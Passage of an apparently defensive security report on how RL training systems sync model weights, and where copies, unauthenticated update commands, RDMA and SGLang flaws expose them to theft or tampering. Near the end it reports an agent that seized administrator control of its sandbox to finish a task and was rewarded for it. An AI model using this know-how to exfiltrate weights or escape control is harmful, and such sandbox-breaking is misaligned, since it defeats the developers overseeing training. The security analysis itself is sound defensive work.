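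2. It uploads the changed positions and their new values as a file, while the inference engine continues to generate rollouts. By default, every tenth upload is an anchor containing all the weights.
3. It pauses the engine and sends it a short message with the name of the bucket and the file.
4. The engine downloads the file, writes the new values into its own copy of the weights and resumes generation.

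One logged update took 9.4 seconds but paused generation for only 1.1 seconds. Hugging Face also tried to avoid the comparison by predicting which weights would change from Adam's running averages, but this found only about 30% of them. The trainer therefore keeps an extra copy of the model in CPU memory, and for now the rollout server does too.

A delta fits only the version the trainer computed it from, so workers have to apply deltas in order. In Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSE system, a worker that is one version behind downloads a single delta. A worker that has just joined or has missed an update downloads the latest anchor and then every delta since. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a 400 megabit-per-second connection, one delta took 3.9 seconds from download to verification, and a new worker needed about 281 seconds for an anchor.

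Each PULSE delta comes with a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights it should produce. If a worker's result does not match the hash, the worker starts again from an anchor. The trainer also signs the files so that a storage provider cannot alter the weights unnoticed, but signatures do not stop the provider from reading them. With the default settings, the storage holds the last ten anchors and 100 deltas, which take up to 151 GB for this model.

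| Model | Full copy | Delta | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | 34–60 times | Measured by Hugging Face |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB | about 130 times | Measured by Miahi and Belilovsky |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | about 43 times | Calculated by Hu and colleagues, without compression |
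| Unnamed model in a "sample setup" | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | about 50 times | Company figures from Fireworks AI |

Smaller transfers matter most on slow networks. When Hu and colleagues switched off RDMA on a cluster of 128 H100s, a full update of a 106-billion-parameter model took 45.6 seconds and a sparse one took 2.3 seconds. A 20.3 GiB delta would take about a minute to send at the speed Jiang, Li and colleagues report between Amazon's regions.

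### Training runs across regions

Hugging Face tested its method with the trainer on one machine, vLLM in a hosted container, and the training task (the word game Wordle) in another container. The three shared no private network. The trainer did not need to accept incoming connections, which removes one way of attacking it. But the weights passed through cloud storage, where anyone with the right access token could have read them.

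Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used the same design for a much larger model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a proprietary model with 1.04 trillion parameters, based on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Cursor ran its own trainer, while Fireworks ran inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. Fireworks quotes Federico Cassano as saying that the run used three and sometimes four clusters around the world.

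After every training step, each training process compared its part of the weights with its previous upload and sent the compressed difference, or delta, to a shared bucket on Amazon's S3 storage service. The processes uploaded at once in the background, so training did not stop. Each inference cluster then downloaded the deltas and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Cursor says a delta was "a handful of gigabytes", less than the Fireworks average. The trainer used a 4-bit format for the forward pass to match fast inference. Coarser formats hide more changes, so lower precision may partly explain why Cursor's deltas were smaller.

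Composer 2 is important evidence because Cursor did not intend to give the model away. To get enough GPUs, Cursor put current copies of the unreleased model on another company's machines on two continents and sent every update through a third company's storage. Fireworks presents this setup as an advantage for developers who cannot assemble one very large cluster, since they can add or remove distant clusters as capacity and prices change.

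Rollout workers can run far from the trainer without deltas, but updates are slow. INTELLECT-2, a decentralized training run by Prime Intellect, sent complete checkpoints through relay servers. Its workers generated rollouts with weights a few updates old while newer ones were on the way (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026, *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*). According to Miahi and Belilovsky, sending the 32-billion-parameter, 62 GB model to the workers took 14 minutes on average.

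A relay server or worker that receives a complete checkpoint can keep it, so a developer can use outside machines freely only if it does not need to keep the model secret. Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSE on grail, a platform where anonymous volunteers generate the rollouts. Training started from public Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, so volunteers who kept the weights gained only what the new training had added. The platform checks whether a volunteer's rollouts came from the right version of the model, which protects the training from cheating but does not prevent volunteers from copying the weights. A closed laboratory therefore could not accept the same arrangement.

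### Sending only an adapter

Another way to send less is to train fewer numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For an *a* × *b* weight matrix, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, of sizes *a* × *r* and *r* × *b*, whose product is added to the original. The adapter has *r*(*a* + *b*) numbers instead of *a* × *b*, which is far fewer when the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the adapter has about 3% as many numbers as the original.

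The rollout workers load the frozen weights once and afterwards receive only new versions of the adapter. Sending the adapter may still be slow over long distances. Li and colleagues report that a rank-64 adapter for a model with 1.7 billion parameters is 139.5 MB. At 62.5 megabits per second, it takes about 18 seconds to send, longer than the 15 seconds of computation between updates. A lower rank makes the adapter smaller but limits what the model can learn. Deltas do not help much, because nearly all the numbers in an adapter change at every step.

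HiLo sends a compressed gradient instead. Each rollout worker keeps its own copy of the adapter and the optimizer's running averages, and uses the gradient to repeat the trainer's update. The trainer uses the same compressed gradient, so both sides arrive at the same adapter if their software behaves identically. In a test on logic puzzles, HiLo sent 1.6% as many bytes as full adapters would require. Models trained this way solved 45.7% of new puzzles on average, compared with 48.6% for those trained with full adapters. The gap narrowed when HiLo sent more bytes. These tests used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and in the logic task the training signal came from a larger model instead of a reward, so they provide little evidence about frontier-scale reinforcement learning.

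Adapters reduce traffic more than they reduce the risk of weight theft. Every rollout replica still needs the complete frozen model, so an attacker who takes over its machines can copy all the weights. But each replica receives the full model only once, when loading it, and a developer can guard one transfer more closely than hundreds.

### What a delta is worth to a thief

The developers of these systems designed deltas to save bandwidth, so the value of a stolen delta must be inferred from its format. A delta is worth little on its own because it contains new values for only around 1% of the weights, and nobody can run a model without the other 99%. A delta in the form of an XOR mask does not contain even those new values.

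A thief who collects more deltas gains new weights only slowly, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. In the 30-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues studied, roughly three quarters of the positions in the tenth update had already changed in an earlier one. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a study in which reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's parameters in total. By that estimate, a thief who recorded every delta from a run would still lack at least 70% of the weights.

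Someone with a matching base can use the same deltas to rebuild the trainer's current BF16 weights exactly. TRL stores anchors, which can serve as that base, in the same bucket as the deltas, so a stolen access token could expose both. A developer could store the anchors somewhere safer, but new and restarted workers would still need access to them.

A thief who has copied one anchor can also keep it up to date with little extra traffic. By the Fireworks figures, the first theft requires copying 1,024 GiB and each later version about 20 GiB, so a traffic limit that stretched the first copy over 50 days would delay each delta by only about one day. The thief may not need every delta, because a stolen model, unlike a rollout worker, can be useful without exactly the right weights. If the deltas contain new values, missing one leaves about 1% of the weights out of date, usually by less than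 1% of their value, and later deltas correct many of them. The model would probably perform almost as well. A missing delta does more damage if the deltas are XOR masks, because later masks may flip the wrong bits.

The base may also be public. If a company starts reinforcement learning directly from an open-weight model, anyone can download the first anchor, so a thief with a complete set of deltas can reconstruct the finished model. Composer 2 was less exposed because Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 before reinforcement learning began. The public weights no longer matched the starting point, so a thief would have needed a copy of the new weights from inside Cursor or one of its suppliers. A closed laboratory that starts from its own secret model has similar protection, unless someone has already stolen that model. In that case, if the laboratory begins a new run from the same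 weights, the thief could use the deltas from that run to update the stolen copy.

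## Which machines and programs end up holding the new weights?

Synchronization is meant to put the trainer's new weights into every rollout replica. Most systems also leave copies in buffers, CPU memory and storage along the way. Some programs that never hold the weights can still read them or control where they go.

### The copies that synchronization creates

The new weights start out split across the trainer's GPUs. In Prime Intellect's test with GLM-5.2, each of 64 GPUs on eight machines held about 25 GB of a 1,600 GB model. When the company broadcast the weights, one of these GPUs gathered every layer in turn, so the whole model passed through a single machine at each update, although that machine never held all of it at once.

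Many systems also keep weights in the CPU memory of the training machines. In LMSYS's system, each training process prepares weights in a 32 GB buffer. For Kimi-K2, these buffers total about 8 TB, eight times the size of the model in FP8, though each process fills its buffer only with layers from its own pipeline stage. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that generates rollouts on cheap cloud GPUs, which the provider can take back at any time. New rollout workers keep joining and need the weights immediately, so every training machine holds the full model in CPU memory for them to fetch. A trainer with eight machines would have eight complete copies in addition to the shards on its GPUs.

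Staging buffers hold weights in transit. In Prime Intellect's design, each rollout GPU needs at least two, so it can receive one group of tensors while it converts the previous one. A buffer contains only a small part of the model at any moment, and the next group soon overwrites that part.

If the trainer and the rollout workers are in different clusters, a store between them may hold a complete copy. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Alibaba. The trainer writes the weights in pieces of about 1 GB to a store in CPU memory, and the rollout workers fetch them over a faster local network. Ye and colleagues report that ByteDance's TensorHub can make a similar temporary copy, at most one in each data centre. TensorHub also moves a copy of a recent version into CPU memory when the last machine holding that version is about to overwrite it.

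Anchors in cloud storage can last much longer. With the default settings of Hugging Face's TRL library, a run of 1,000 updates produces about 100 complete copies of the weights, which stay in the bucket until someone deletes them. Hugging Face's edge cache, which speeds up repeated downloads of the same file, may hold more copies.

The new weights finally reach the GPU memory of each rollout replica, which holds the live copy. TRL's rollout server also keeps a second copy in CPU memory, because vLLM's loading code requires complete tensors and a delta contains only parts of them.

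### Programs that can read or redirect the weights

The inference engine has to read the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls the engine, or a plug-in running inside it, can copy them. TRL applies its deltas with a plug-in of about 30 lines. vLLM loads the plug-in at start-up, and every weight passes through it. LMSYS's method relies on an SGLang function that gives the caller the details needed to reach an engine's weights over the network. The function is part of a mechanism that lets a new engine load its weights from a running one.

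Orchestrators start the workers and decide when each one gets its weights and from where. In *DORA*, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, the orchestrator regularly decides which version of the model each group of accelerators should run and has the groups copy the weights from one another. In ByteDance's production cluster, a program starts extra rollout workers on spare GPUs whenever tasks pile up, and each new replica fetches a complete copy of the weights. An attacker who could add a machine to the list of workers might receive the weights without breaking into the trainer or any existing replica.

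Metadata services can show an attacker where the weights are, even though they hold none themselves. Any worker can ask TensorHub's central server for a list of all available versions and the replicas that hold them, and Prime Intellect's ModelExpress directory contains the memory address of every shard on the trainer.

Storage credentials matter most in systems that use a bucket. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the rollout server's container received an access token in its configuration and could obtain the weights without connecting directly to the trainer. The company lists as an advantage that the trainer doesn't have to track how many replicas exist or where they are. This is a drawback for security because the trainer has no list of the machines that hold its weights, so the developer has to rely on the storage provider's access records.

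### Counting copies and machines

Three numbers describe how exposed a run is. The first is the number of complete copies of the model. The second is the number of machines that hold any part of it, since each needs protection. The third is the smallest number of machines an attacker must control to assemble one complete copy, which can be called the assembly threshold.

In Prime Intellect's layout for GLM-5.2, the trainer occupies eight machines and each rollout replica occupies four. With R replicas, and counting only the live weights on GPUs, there are

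1 + R complete copies on 8 + 4R machines.

The company's test had one replica, which gives two copies on 12 machines. Ten replicas would give 11 copies on 48 machines.

The assembly threshold is four in both cases, because the four machines of one replica together hold the whole model. Additional replicas do not lower the threshold, but they make it easier to reach. If every replica divides the model in the same way, an attacker needs one machine holding each of the four parts, and these machines can come from different replicas (at worst, their versions would differ by an update or two). With ten replicas, about 11% of the possible sets of four rollout machines (10,000 of 91,390) contain a complete model. An attacker with eight randomly chosen rollout machines would have all four parts about 70% of the time.

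Spreading each replica over eight machines instead of four would raise the threshold to eight. Eight machines chosen at random from the 80 in the rollout fleet would then contain a complete model only about 0.3% of the time. But there would be 88 machines to protect instead of 48. Spreading replicas over more than eight machines would not raise the threshold further, because the trainer itself occupies only eight.

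These probabilities assume an attacker breaks into machines one at a time and at random. Rollout machines usually run identical software, so the same flaw may let an attacker into all of them. The threshold is more useful against an attacker with physical access to a few machines, or an employee who can log in to only some of them.

### When one machine is enough

The threshold of four also assumes that each machine can obtain only the shards it stores. Several common designs break this assumption.

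Jiang and colleagues name Miles, verl and AReaL among the training frameworks that send the full model to every rollout worker, which then keeps only its own shard. If the model is split across four rollout machines, an attacker on any one of them could record the whole model as it arrives, even though that machine stores only a quarter of it. With direct transfers, which developers adopted for speed, each machine receives only its own shard, so an attacker would need to compromise all four to collect the full model.

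Gathering shards can reduce the number of training machines an attacker must compromise to get the full weights. In LMSYS's method, the GPUs in each pipeline stage exchange shards until each GPU has received all of that stage's tensors. The trainer for Kimi-K2 has eight stages on 32 machines, so an attacker who recorded these exchanges would need eight machines, one from each stage. In a system like *RLBoost*, where every training machine keeps the full model in CPU memory, one machine is enough.

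Anyone with a credential that can read every shard can copy the whole model, however widely the developer spreads it. In Prime Intellect's design, every rollout GPU reads from every trainer GPU that serves weights, because its own share may be scattered over many of them. Unless something restricts each worker to its share, a program on one machine could use the published addresses to read all 64 shards. In TensorHub, each worker states which shard it needs when it connects. If the server doesn't check that statement, one program could request every shard in turn. If the weights are in a storage bucket, an attacker with a stolen token can download them without using any of the developer's machines.

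An attacker would have little trouble finding room for the stolen copy. Each machine in the tests by Ye and colleagues had 1,800 GB of CPU memory, more than GLM-5.2 takes up in BF16.

### Why a low-precision copy is still a working model

The rollout copies of GLM-5.2 are smaller than the trainer's copy because the workers convert the weights from BF16 to FP8 on arrival. This halves the bytes per weight and reduces the model from 1,600 GB to roughly 800 GB, plus a small amount for the scale factors. Each of a replica's 32 GPUs then holds about 25 GB of weights, which leaves most of its memory for the intermediate results of many long rollouts. Someone running a stolen copy for a few users could use less hardware, because a machine with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for the whole FP8 model.

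FP8 stores each weight less precisely, but the errors are small compared with the weights, and many cancel out when the GPU adds up thousands of products. In the small model that NVIDIA tested, the probability of a token typically changed by only about 10%. The training run itself is better evidence of the low-precision copy's quality, because that copy generates all the rollouts used for training. If it were much worse than the original, the training would fail.

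The rollout copy lacks the data needed to continue the run. A trainer that uses Adam commonly stores a BF16 copy, an FP32 master copy and two FP32 running averages, or 14 bytes per weight before gradients. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 14 TB, compared with 1 TB for the FP8 copy. A thief with only the FP8 copy could not resume the developer's run exactly where it stopped, but could still use the model and train it further. The FP8 copies therefore need the same protection as the trainer's weights. They are also half the size of the BF16 version, so a thief can copy them out in half the time.

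### Fleet sizes in published runs

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, gives one of the clearest descriptions of a rollout fleet. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used eight machines for training and 20 for generation, with a complete copy of the weights on each of the 20. The 7-billion-parameter model used two machines for training and seven for generation, with a complete copy on each generation GPU, or 56 copies assuming eight GPUs per machine. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs on only three machines, one for the trainer and one for each of two rollout engines.

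The table below counts the trainer's weights as one copy, except in the two runs by Ye and colleagues, where the trainers also generate rollouts and hold many replicas. The totals follow from published GPU counts and exclude copies in CPU memory and storage.

| Run | Complete live copies | Machines | Machines per rollout copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | 57 | 9 | 1, shared by eight copies |
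| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | 21 | 28 | 1 |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues, 260 billion parameters | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues, 1 trillion parameters (mock weights) | 64 | 128 | 2 |
| LMSYS, Kimi-K2 | 9 | 64 | 4 |
| Prime Intellect, GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Small models tend to have many copies and a threshold of one machine, while the largest models have a threshold of two to four. Cluster size is a poor guide to the number of copies. *Olmo 3*'s smaller model had 57 copies on 72 GPUs, and Kimi-K2 had nine on 512.

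Developers also have a reason to add replicas, because generating rollouts can take much longer than training on them. *Olmo 3* reports that a step in a representative run took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took only 125. The 32-billion-parameter model's trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. The paper estimates that generation would have to become more than eight times faster before training became the bottleneck. Reaching that speed only by adding machines would require more than 160 rollout copies instead of 20.

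*DORA* describes a system whose rollout fleet runs several versions of the model at once. Each group of accelerators with its own copy runs one version. A long rollout finishes on the version that started it, while other groups move on to newer ones. The developer sets the maximum number of versions, and the system drops the oldest only when all its rollouts are complete. Meituan used this system to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators. In its measurements of that model, it divided the experts among 128 accelerators. If each copy used 128 accelerators, the cluster had room for at most 32 copies.

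Keeping several versions does not increase the number of copies, since each group still holds only one. But old versions stay in memory longer, which gives a thief who copies slowly more time to take a consistent set of weights. The older versions are also nearly as valuable as the newest. In one run Meituan analysed, the share of problems the model solved rose by only about 0.11 percentage points per step, so a version three steps old was about 0.34 points behind.

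### What closed developers have disclosed

The best evidence about proprietary models comes from companies that published papers on their training systems, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

In a production run disclosed by Alibaba, Gao and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, the company's programming product, on more than 3,000 GPUs for a week. The run used five GPUs for generation for every one for training, so roughly 2,500 GPUs held the rollout copies of the weights. The paper does not give the number of GPUs per copy. At 32, as in the GLM-5.2 test, there would have been about 78 copies.

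ByteDance, which keeps most of its leading models closed, uses TensorHub in production. Ye and colleagues do not report the size of ByteDance's production runs, but the machines they describe as holding weights include permanent rollout workers, workers in other data centres, and workers on spare GPUs that the cluster can reclaim at any moment. The cluster shuts down the workers on spare GPUs without warning, so the rollout program has no chance to erase the weights, and the machine's operator has to clear its memory before anyone else uses it.

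Jiang and colleagues installed WeightBridge in an internal training framework at Meta and report that transfers there became up to 11 times faster, but they do not say how many replicas or machines it served.

None of these disclosures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so outsiders can only estimate how many copies of the weights their runs hold. The largest published configuration, in the Beam report, has 8,576 GPUs for inference. With 32 GPUs per replica, it could hold 268 complete copies on 1,072 machines.

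## Where is the synchronization path weakly protected?

Most published synchronization software relies on the surrounding network for protection. Inference engines may accept commands to replace their weights without checking who sent them, and RDMA and NCCL normally carry the weights unencrypted. An attacker who gets onto the internal network may therefore be able to copy or alter the weights. The software's developers acknowledge this and rely on users to keep attackers off the network.

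### Commands that load and replace weights

An inference engine such as vLLM usually runs as an HTTP server. The same server receives both prompts and weight-update commands.

Operators can set an API key, a secret that callers send with their requests. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the key protects only certain groups of addresses, mainly those for generating text. Callers can set up a weight transfer, replace the weights or pause generation without it. The HTTP update commands work only in development mode, according to vLLM's *Weight Transfer* guide and *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which announced the commands. But the *Security* page advises operators never to use development mode in production, because it also opens an "extremely dangerous" command that can run arbitrary functions inside the engine.

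A developer who updates weights over HTTP must therefore expose both kinds of command to anyone who can reach the server. SkyRL, one of the libraries in Hugging Face's survey, controls vLLM over HTTP. vLLM also offers update commands through gRPC, another protocol for calls between programs, but that service has no authentication or encryption either. vLLM's developers recommend running the server on a private network, behind a proxy that lets only approved requests through.

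SGLang is stricter. Its weight-update commands require an admin key separate from the ordinary API key, and the server rejects them if the operator has not set an admin key.

A flaw disclosed in 2026, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-15978, shows why such a rule is necessary. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that a remote attacker could use two commands on SGLang servers without API keys to start an NCCL broadcast and receive all the model's weights. This is the most direct evidence that attackers could steal weights through the synchronization software itself. SGLang's documentation does not mention the CERT/CC report, so it is unclear whether the admin key fully fixes the flaw. The report also describes a status command that revealed the server's API keys if the operator had set only the admin key.

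NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for its Dynamo serving software describe the assumption behind most of these designs. Outside clients may reach only the text-generation service, through a gateway that checks who they are. Everything else, including the RDMA network and the ModelExpress directory, belongs on a trusted network.

Many control interfaces inside that network have no authentication of their own. In installations managed by NVIDIA's operator software, any program in the cluster can reach the control server on each worker. The software includes no rules about which programs may connect to which, so the developer has to write them. NVIDIA warns that "Network reachability is not authorization". Dynamo supports encryption and certificates for requests between its components, which NVIDIA recommends in addition to isolation.

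### What RDMA and NCCL check

A memory region is memory that a program registers for RDMA, and an rkey is the region's access key. The program can allow only reading from the region, or writing to it as well.

*Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, explains that the card carries out a request if it belongs to an existing connection, carries the right key for the region and asks for an address within that region. The card does not check which user or program sent the request, so anyone who can present the right numbers gets the data. At the 45 GB per second that Prime Intellect measured for each card, a reader with access to all of the trainer's weights could copy GLM-5.2's 1,600 GB in about 36 seconds.

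The weights are poorly protected in transit. RoCEv2, the common form of RDMA over Ethernet, sends every packet in plain text, including the weights and the access key. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who designed an encrypted variant called sRDMA, point out that someone listening on the network can read and alter the packets. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) confirms that RDMA still has no built-in encryption, although *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that many network cards can add it in hardware.

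An attacker may be able to inject packets without eavesdropping on the connection first. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) tested RoCE network cards and InfiniBand, whose protocol RoCEv2 uses. They gained unauthorized access to memory and injected packets into other users' connections. According to Xing and colleagues' summary, the cards generated connection numbers and keys in predictable patterns. Packets also carry a sequence number, but an attacker could try every possible value in 10 to 23 seconds, depending on the card. In another test, one or two machines sent so many requests that other clients' reading speed fell by a factor of eight to ten. An attacker could use this method to delay weight updates, though not to steal the weights.

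RDMA has finer controls, such as limiting a key to one connection, but programmers seldom use them. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found that none did so.

Much of this research concerns public clouds, where strangers share the network, and the measurements come from cards on sale in 2021. Newer cards may generate keys less predictably, but that would not help against someone who can read the keys from unencrypted packets, or against a hijacked rollout worker that already has them.

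Theft by RDMA is also hard to detect from the machine that holds the weights. In an ordinary transfer, a program on that machine receives the request and can record who made it. In a one-sided read, the network card returns the data without involving the processor, so no program receives the request or records who made it. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that a request that bypasses the operating system also bypasses all of its access checks. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a stolen key therefore allows fast, undetected copying.

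The traffic is still visible on the network. Xing and colleagues put access rules and logging into programmable switches, and report that this did not slow transfers. Traffic volume could also reveal unusual reads. In Prime Intellect's test, each rollout GPU received about 110 GB per update, so a GPU that suddenly read 1,600 GB would stand out if operators tracked per-GPU volume.

NCCL adds no comparable protection. Between machines it normally uses RDMA, or ordinary network connections where RDMA is unavailable, so a broadcast travels unencrypted unless the network encrypts it. Programs often set up NCCL groups with PyTorch Distributed, a package for communication between processes. According to the PyTorch guidance that vLLM's developers quote, the package has no authorization "for performance reasons", sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The server that group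 members use to find one another listens on all of its machine's network interfaces by default. An NCCL group's fixed size offers some accidental protection, because nobody can join once the group is full. The SGLang flaw got around this by letting the attacker make the engine start a new broadcast.

### Push compared with pull

The direction of an RDMA transfer determines which machines need keys to which memory.

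| Method | Who holds keys to whose memory | What a hijacked rollout worker can copy | Whose weights it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer pushes | The trainer can write to every worker | The weights the trainer sends it | Its own |
| Workers pull from the trainer | Every worker can read from the trainer | Any shard the trainer makes readable | Its own, and the trainer's if the region allows writing |
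| Workers pull from one another | Workers can read from other workers | Any shard it can locate | Its own, and those of workers that copy from it |

Push is better for secrecy because a worker never needs access to the trainer's memory. However, someone who obtains the trainer's keys can overwrite weights throughout the fleet. In Perplexity's design, the inference machines would not detect this because they take no part in the transfer. Push adds little risk if an attacker has taken over the trainer, since they already have the weights and can alter them at the source. It adds more risk if the keys leak from a controller that plans transfers but never handles the weights.

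Pull lets the workers, the most numerous machines, read the trainer's copy of the weights, which is the most valuable. Developers can limit the damage by making the trainer's memory read-only and exposing only part of it at a time. Prime Intellect's trainer reuses its staging memory for the next group of tensors once the workers have read the last one. A thief restricted to that memory would have to copy each group during the update, before the next one replaced it. One network card can carry about 175 GB in 3.9 seconds, so a thief using one card would need about nine updates to copy the whole model. The workers report back when they finish reading, and the trainer can log these reports, but a thief could read the memory without reporting.

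### Flaws in the receiving software

Python programs often exchange data in a format called pickle. Loading pickle data can run code hidden in it, so an attacker who can send such data to a program may gain control of its machine. On a rollout worker, that control would include access to the model weights in memory.

SGLang has had a series of these flaws. The table also includes two of a different kind, which reveal keys or weights directly.

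| Flaw | Published | Affected part of SGLang | What an attacker could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10164 | September 2025 | Command that loads weights from memory | Run code | GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) |
| CVE-2026-3059 | March 2026 | Image and video generation | Run code | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-3060 | March 2026 | Splitting of encoder work between machines | Run code | CERT/CC |
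| CVE-2026-7304 | 2026 | Optional custom processing of outputs | Run code | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-14890 | 2026 | Backup service for expert parallelism | Run code | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-15969 | 2026 | Command that loads LoRA adapters | Run code | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-15976 | 2026 | Command that loads weights from disk | Run code with a malicious model file | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-15977 | 2026 | Status command | Obtain API keys | CERT/CC |
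| CVE-2026-15978 | 2026 | Commands that broadcast weights | Copy all the weights | CERT/CC |

Several of these flaws are in the commands that reinforcement learning uses. The earliest, CVE-2025-10164, affected SGLang version 0.4.6. *CVE-2025-10164* (2025), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes that a working attack was public and that SGLang's developers had not responded to the report. ManageEngine's *CVE-2025-10164* entry lists version 0.5.4 as the fix. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives that flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists a patch on 8 April, 27 days after publication.

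Repairs can also fail. SGLang had a filter that blocked dangerous operations in pickle data, but the filter's list of forbidden operations was incomplete, which made CVE-2026-15969 possible. It is safer to accept only a format that cannot contain code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face uses for its deltas.

Most of these flaws can be exploited only under certain conditions. CVE-2026-3059, for instance, affects only servers with multimodal generation turned on, and the attacker must be able to reach a particular port. A rollout fleet that generates only text on a closed network would not be vulnerable to it. But CERT/CC also described a scheduler (CVE-2026-7301) that accepted connections on every network interface by default, so an operator could expose it without meaning to.

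Similar openness is a documented design decision in Ray and PyTorch Distributed, so developers should not expect a patch to remove it. Under Ray's security model, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run any code on any machine in it. vLLM follows this model and treats the whole cluster as equally trustworthy. When vLLM runs on several machines through Ray, its main process by default copies nearly all of its environment variables to the workers. These variables often include passwords and cloud storage keys. A rollout worker could therefore receive a token for a storage bucket containing every anchor, even if its task doesn't require that access. Operators can exclude variables by name.

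vLLM also loads files from its cache folders without verifying them, and some of the formats can contain code. Anyone who can write to a shared cache may thus be able to take over the engines that read it.

### Tampering with an update

An attacker who can write to a rollout worker's memory or send it a false update can change the model that generates the training data. The trainer's weights stay intact at first, but the trainer then learns from the altered model's rollouts. An attacker could also prevent learning by making every attempt at a problem fail, since a group of equal scores gives GRPO no learning signal.

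Libraries that scale each update by π/μ, the ratio of the current model's probability to the rollout worker's, have some protection. If an altered worker chooses a token with probability 0.5 and the trainer's model gives it a probability of 0.001, the ratio is 0.002, so the token has almost no influence on the update. Engineers also monitor the gap between the two models, because ordinary software differences can disrupt training. But the rollout worker supplies μ, so an attacker who controls the whole engine could report false values. An attacker who controls only the weights could make changes too small to stand out, though smaller changes would also have less effect on what the model learns.

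Version numbers do not help detect altered weights. vLLM and SGLang can both label weights with a version, but each has a command that changes the label without changing the weights.

How long the tampering lasts depends on the type of update. A full-weight update replaces everything, so the attacker has to alter the weights again each time. A delta replaces only about 1% of the weights and may leave most of the alterations in place. In TRL, a change to the rollout server's second copy in CPU memory could survive until the next anchor, up to ten updates later. PULSE's hashes would reveal the change at the next update. (Signatures can stop false updates from being accepted, but do not protect weights already in memory.)

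The RDMA studies show that attackers can alter memory, but they do not measure how this affects a training run. The risk of theft is better supported, because theft requires only that the copied weights work.

### When is the cluster trustworthy?

The tools' developers respond to these criticisms by saying they built the tools for trusted clusters. This is reasonable for a developer that owns its machines, runs only its own software on them and separates them from every other network. An outsider then cannot send the commands described above, and checking every message would slow training for little benefit.

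*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) also treats training clusters as the safer setting. It scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory to protect models that serve customers on rented hardware. It leaves training for later work because training weights are short-lived and stay on a few tightly managed clusters.

A rollout fleet doesn't fit that description well. It runs an inference engine, and its machines may belong to someone else, as they did when Cursor trained Composer 2. The weights also last longer than they appear to, because each update changes so few of them that someone who copied GPU memory slowly over several updates would still get a nearly consistent model.

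People and programs inside a well-isolated cluster can still compromise it. RAND's scale requires protection against insiders from SL3 upwards, and an employee with access to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines. Attackers can also get in through outside software. Jain and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression package, as an example of how one compromised component can expose otherwise isolated machines. Programs that the model writes during training are a further risk.

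The assumption fails when the trainer and the rollout workers share no private network. In Hugging Face's Wordle demonstration, the hosted vLLM server ran in development mode and listened on all network interfaces, and the trainer called it over the internet. The model was a public one with 1.7 billion parameters, so a thief would have gained little. If the model were secret and the settings were the same, only the hosting platform's access controls would keep a stranger from reaching the update commands.

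## What changes when rollouts run code and use tools?

A rollout on a mathematics problem can consist entirely of text. In an agentic rollout, the model also writes commands, which a program runs on a computer, and it reads each result before writing the next command. A model fixing a software bug may repeat this dozens of times as it opens files, edits them and runs tests.

Developers run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code can reach. Some sandboxes are containers, which share the operating system kernel of the machine they run on. Others are virtual machines, which have their own kernel and are usually harder to escape. Nobody reviews the code before it runs, and the model that writes it is still in training. The job that runs this untrusted code also keeps sending out the newest weights.

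Training can also make a model better at escaping. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes an agent (a model working with tools) that had to set the time of a social media post on a website with no function for doing so. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the system, and changed the time. It received a reward for this, which can reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the incident.

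### Three kinds of traffic

*Reinforcement learning is an infrastructure problem* (Liu, Frye and Walters, 2026) divides a training system into a trainer, inference engines and isolated environments. The environments are containers, and there can be thousands to millions of them. Three kinds of traffic connect these parts to one another and to the outside.

| Traffic | Endpoints | Content | What it needs to reach |
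|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trainer or weight store, and inference engines | Up to hundreds of gigabytes per update | Only the engines |
| Tokens | Inference engine and environment | Commands and their results | One program that passes messages between the two |
| The sandbox's own traffic | Sandbox and package stores, websites or other services | Anything the code sends or downloads | As little as the task allows |

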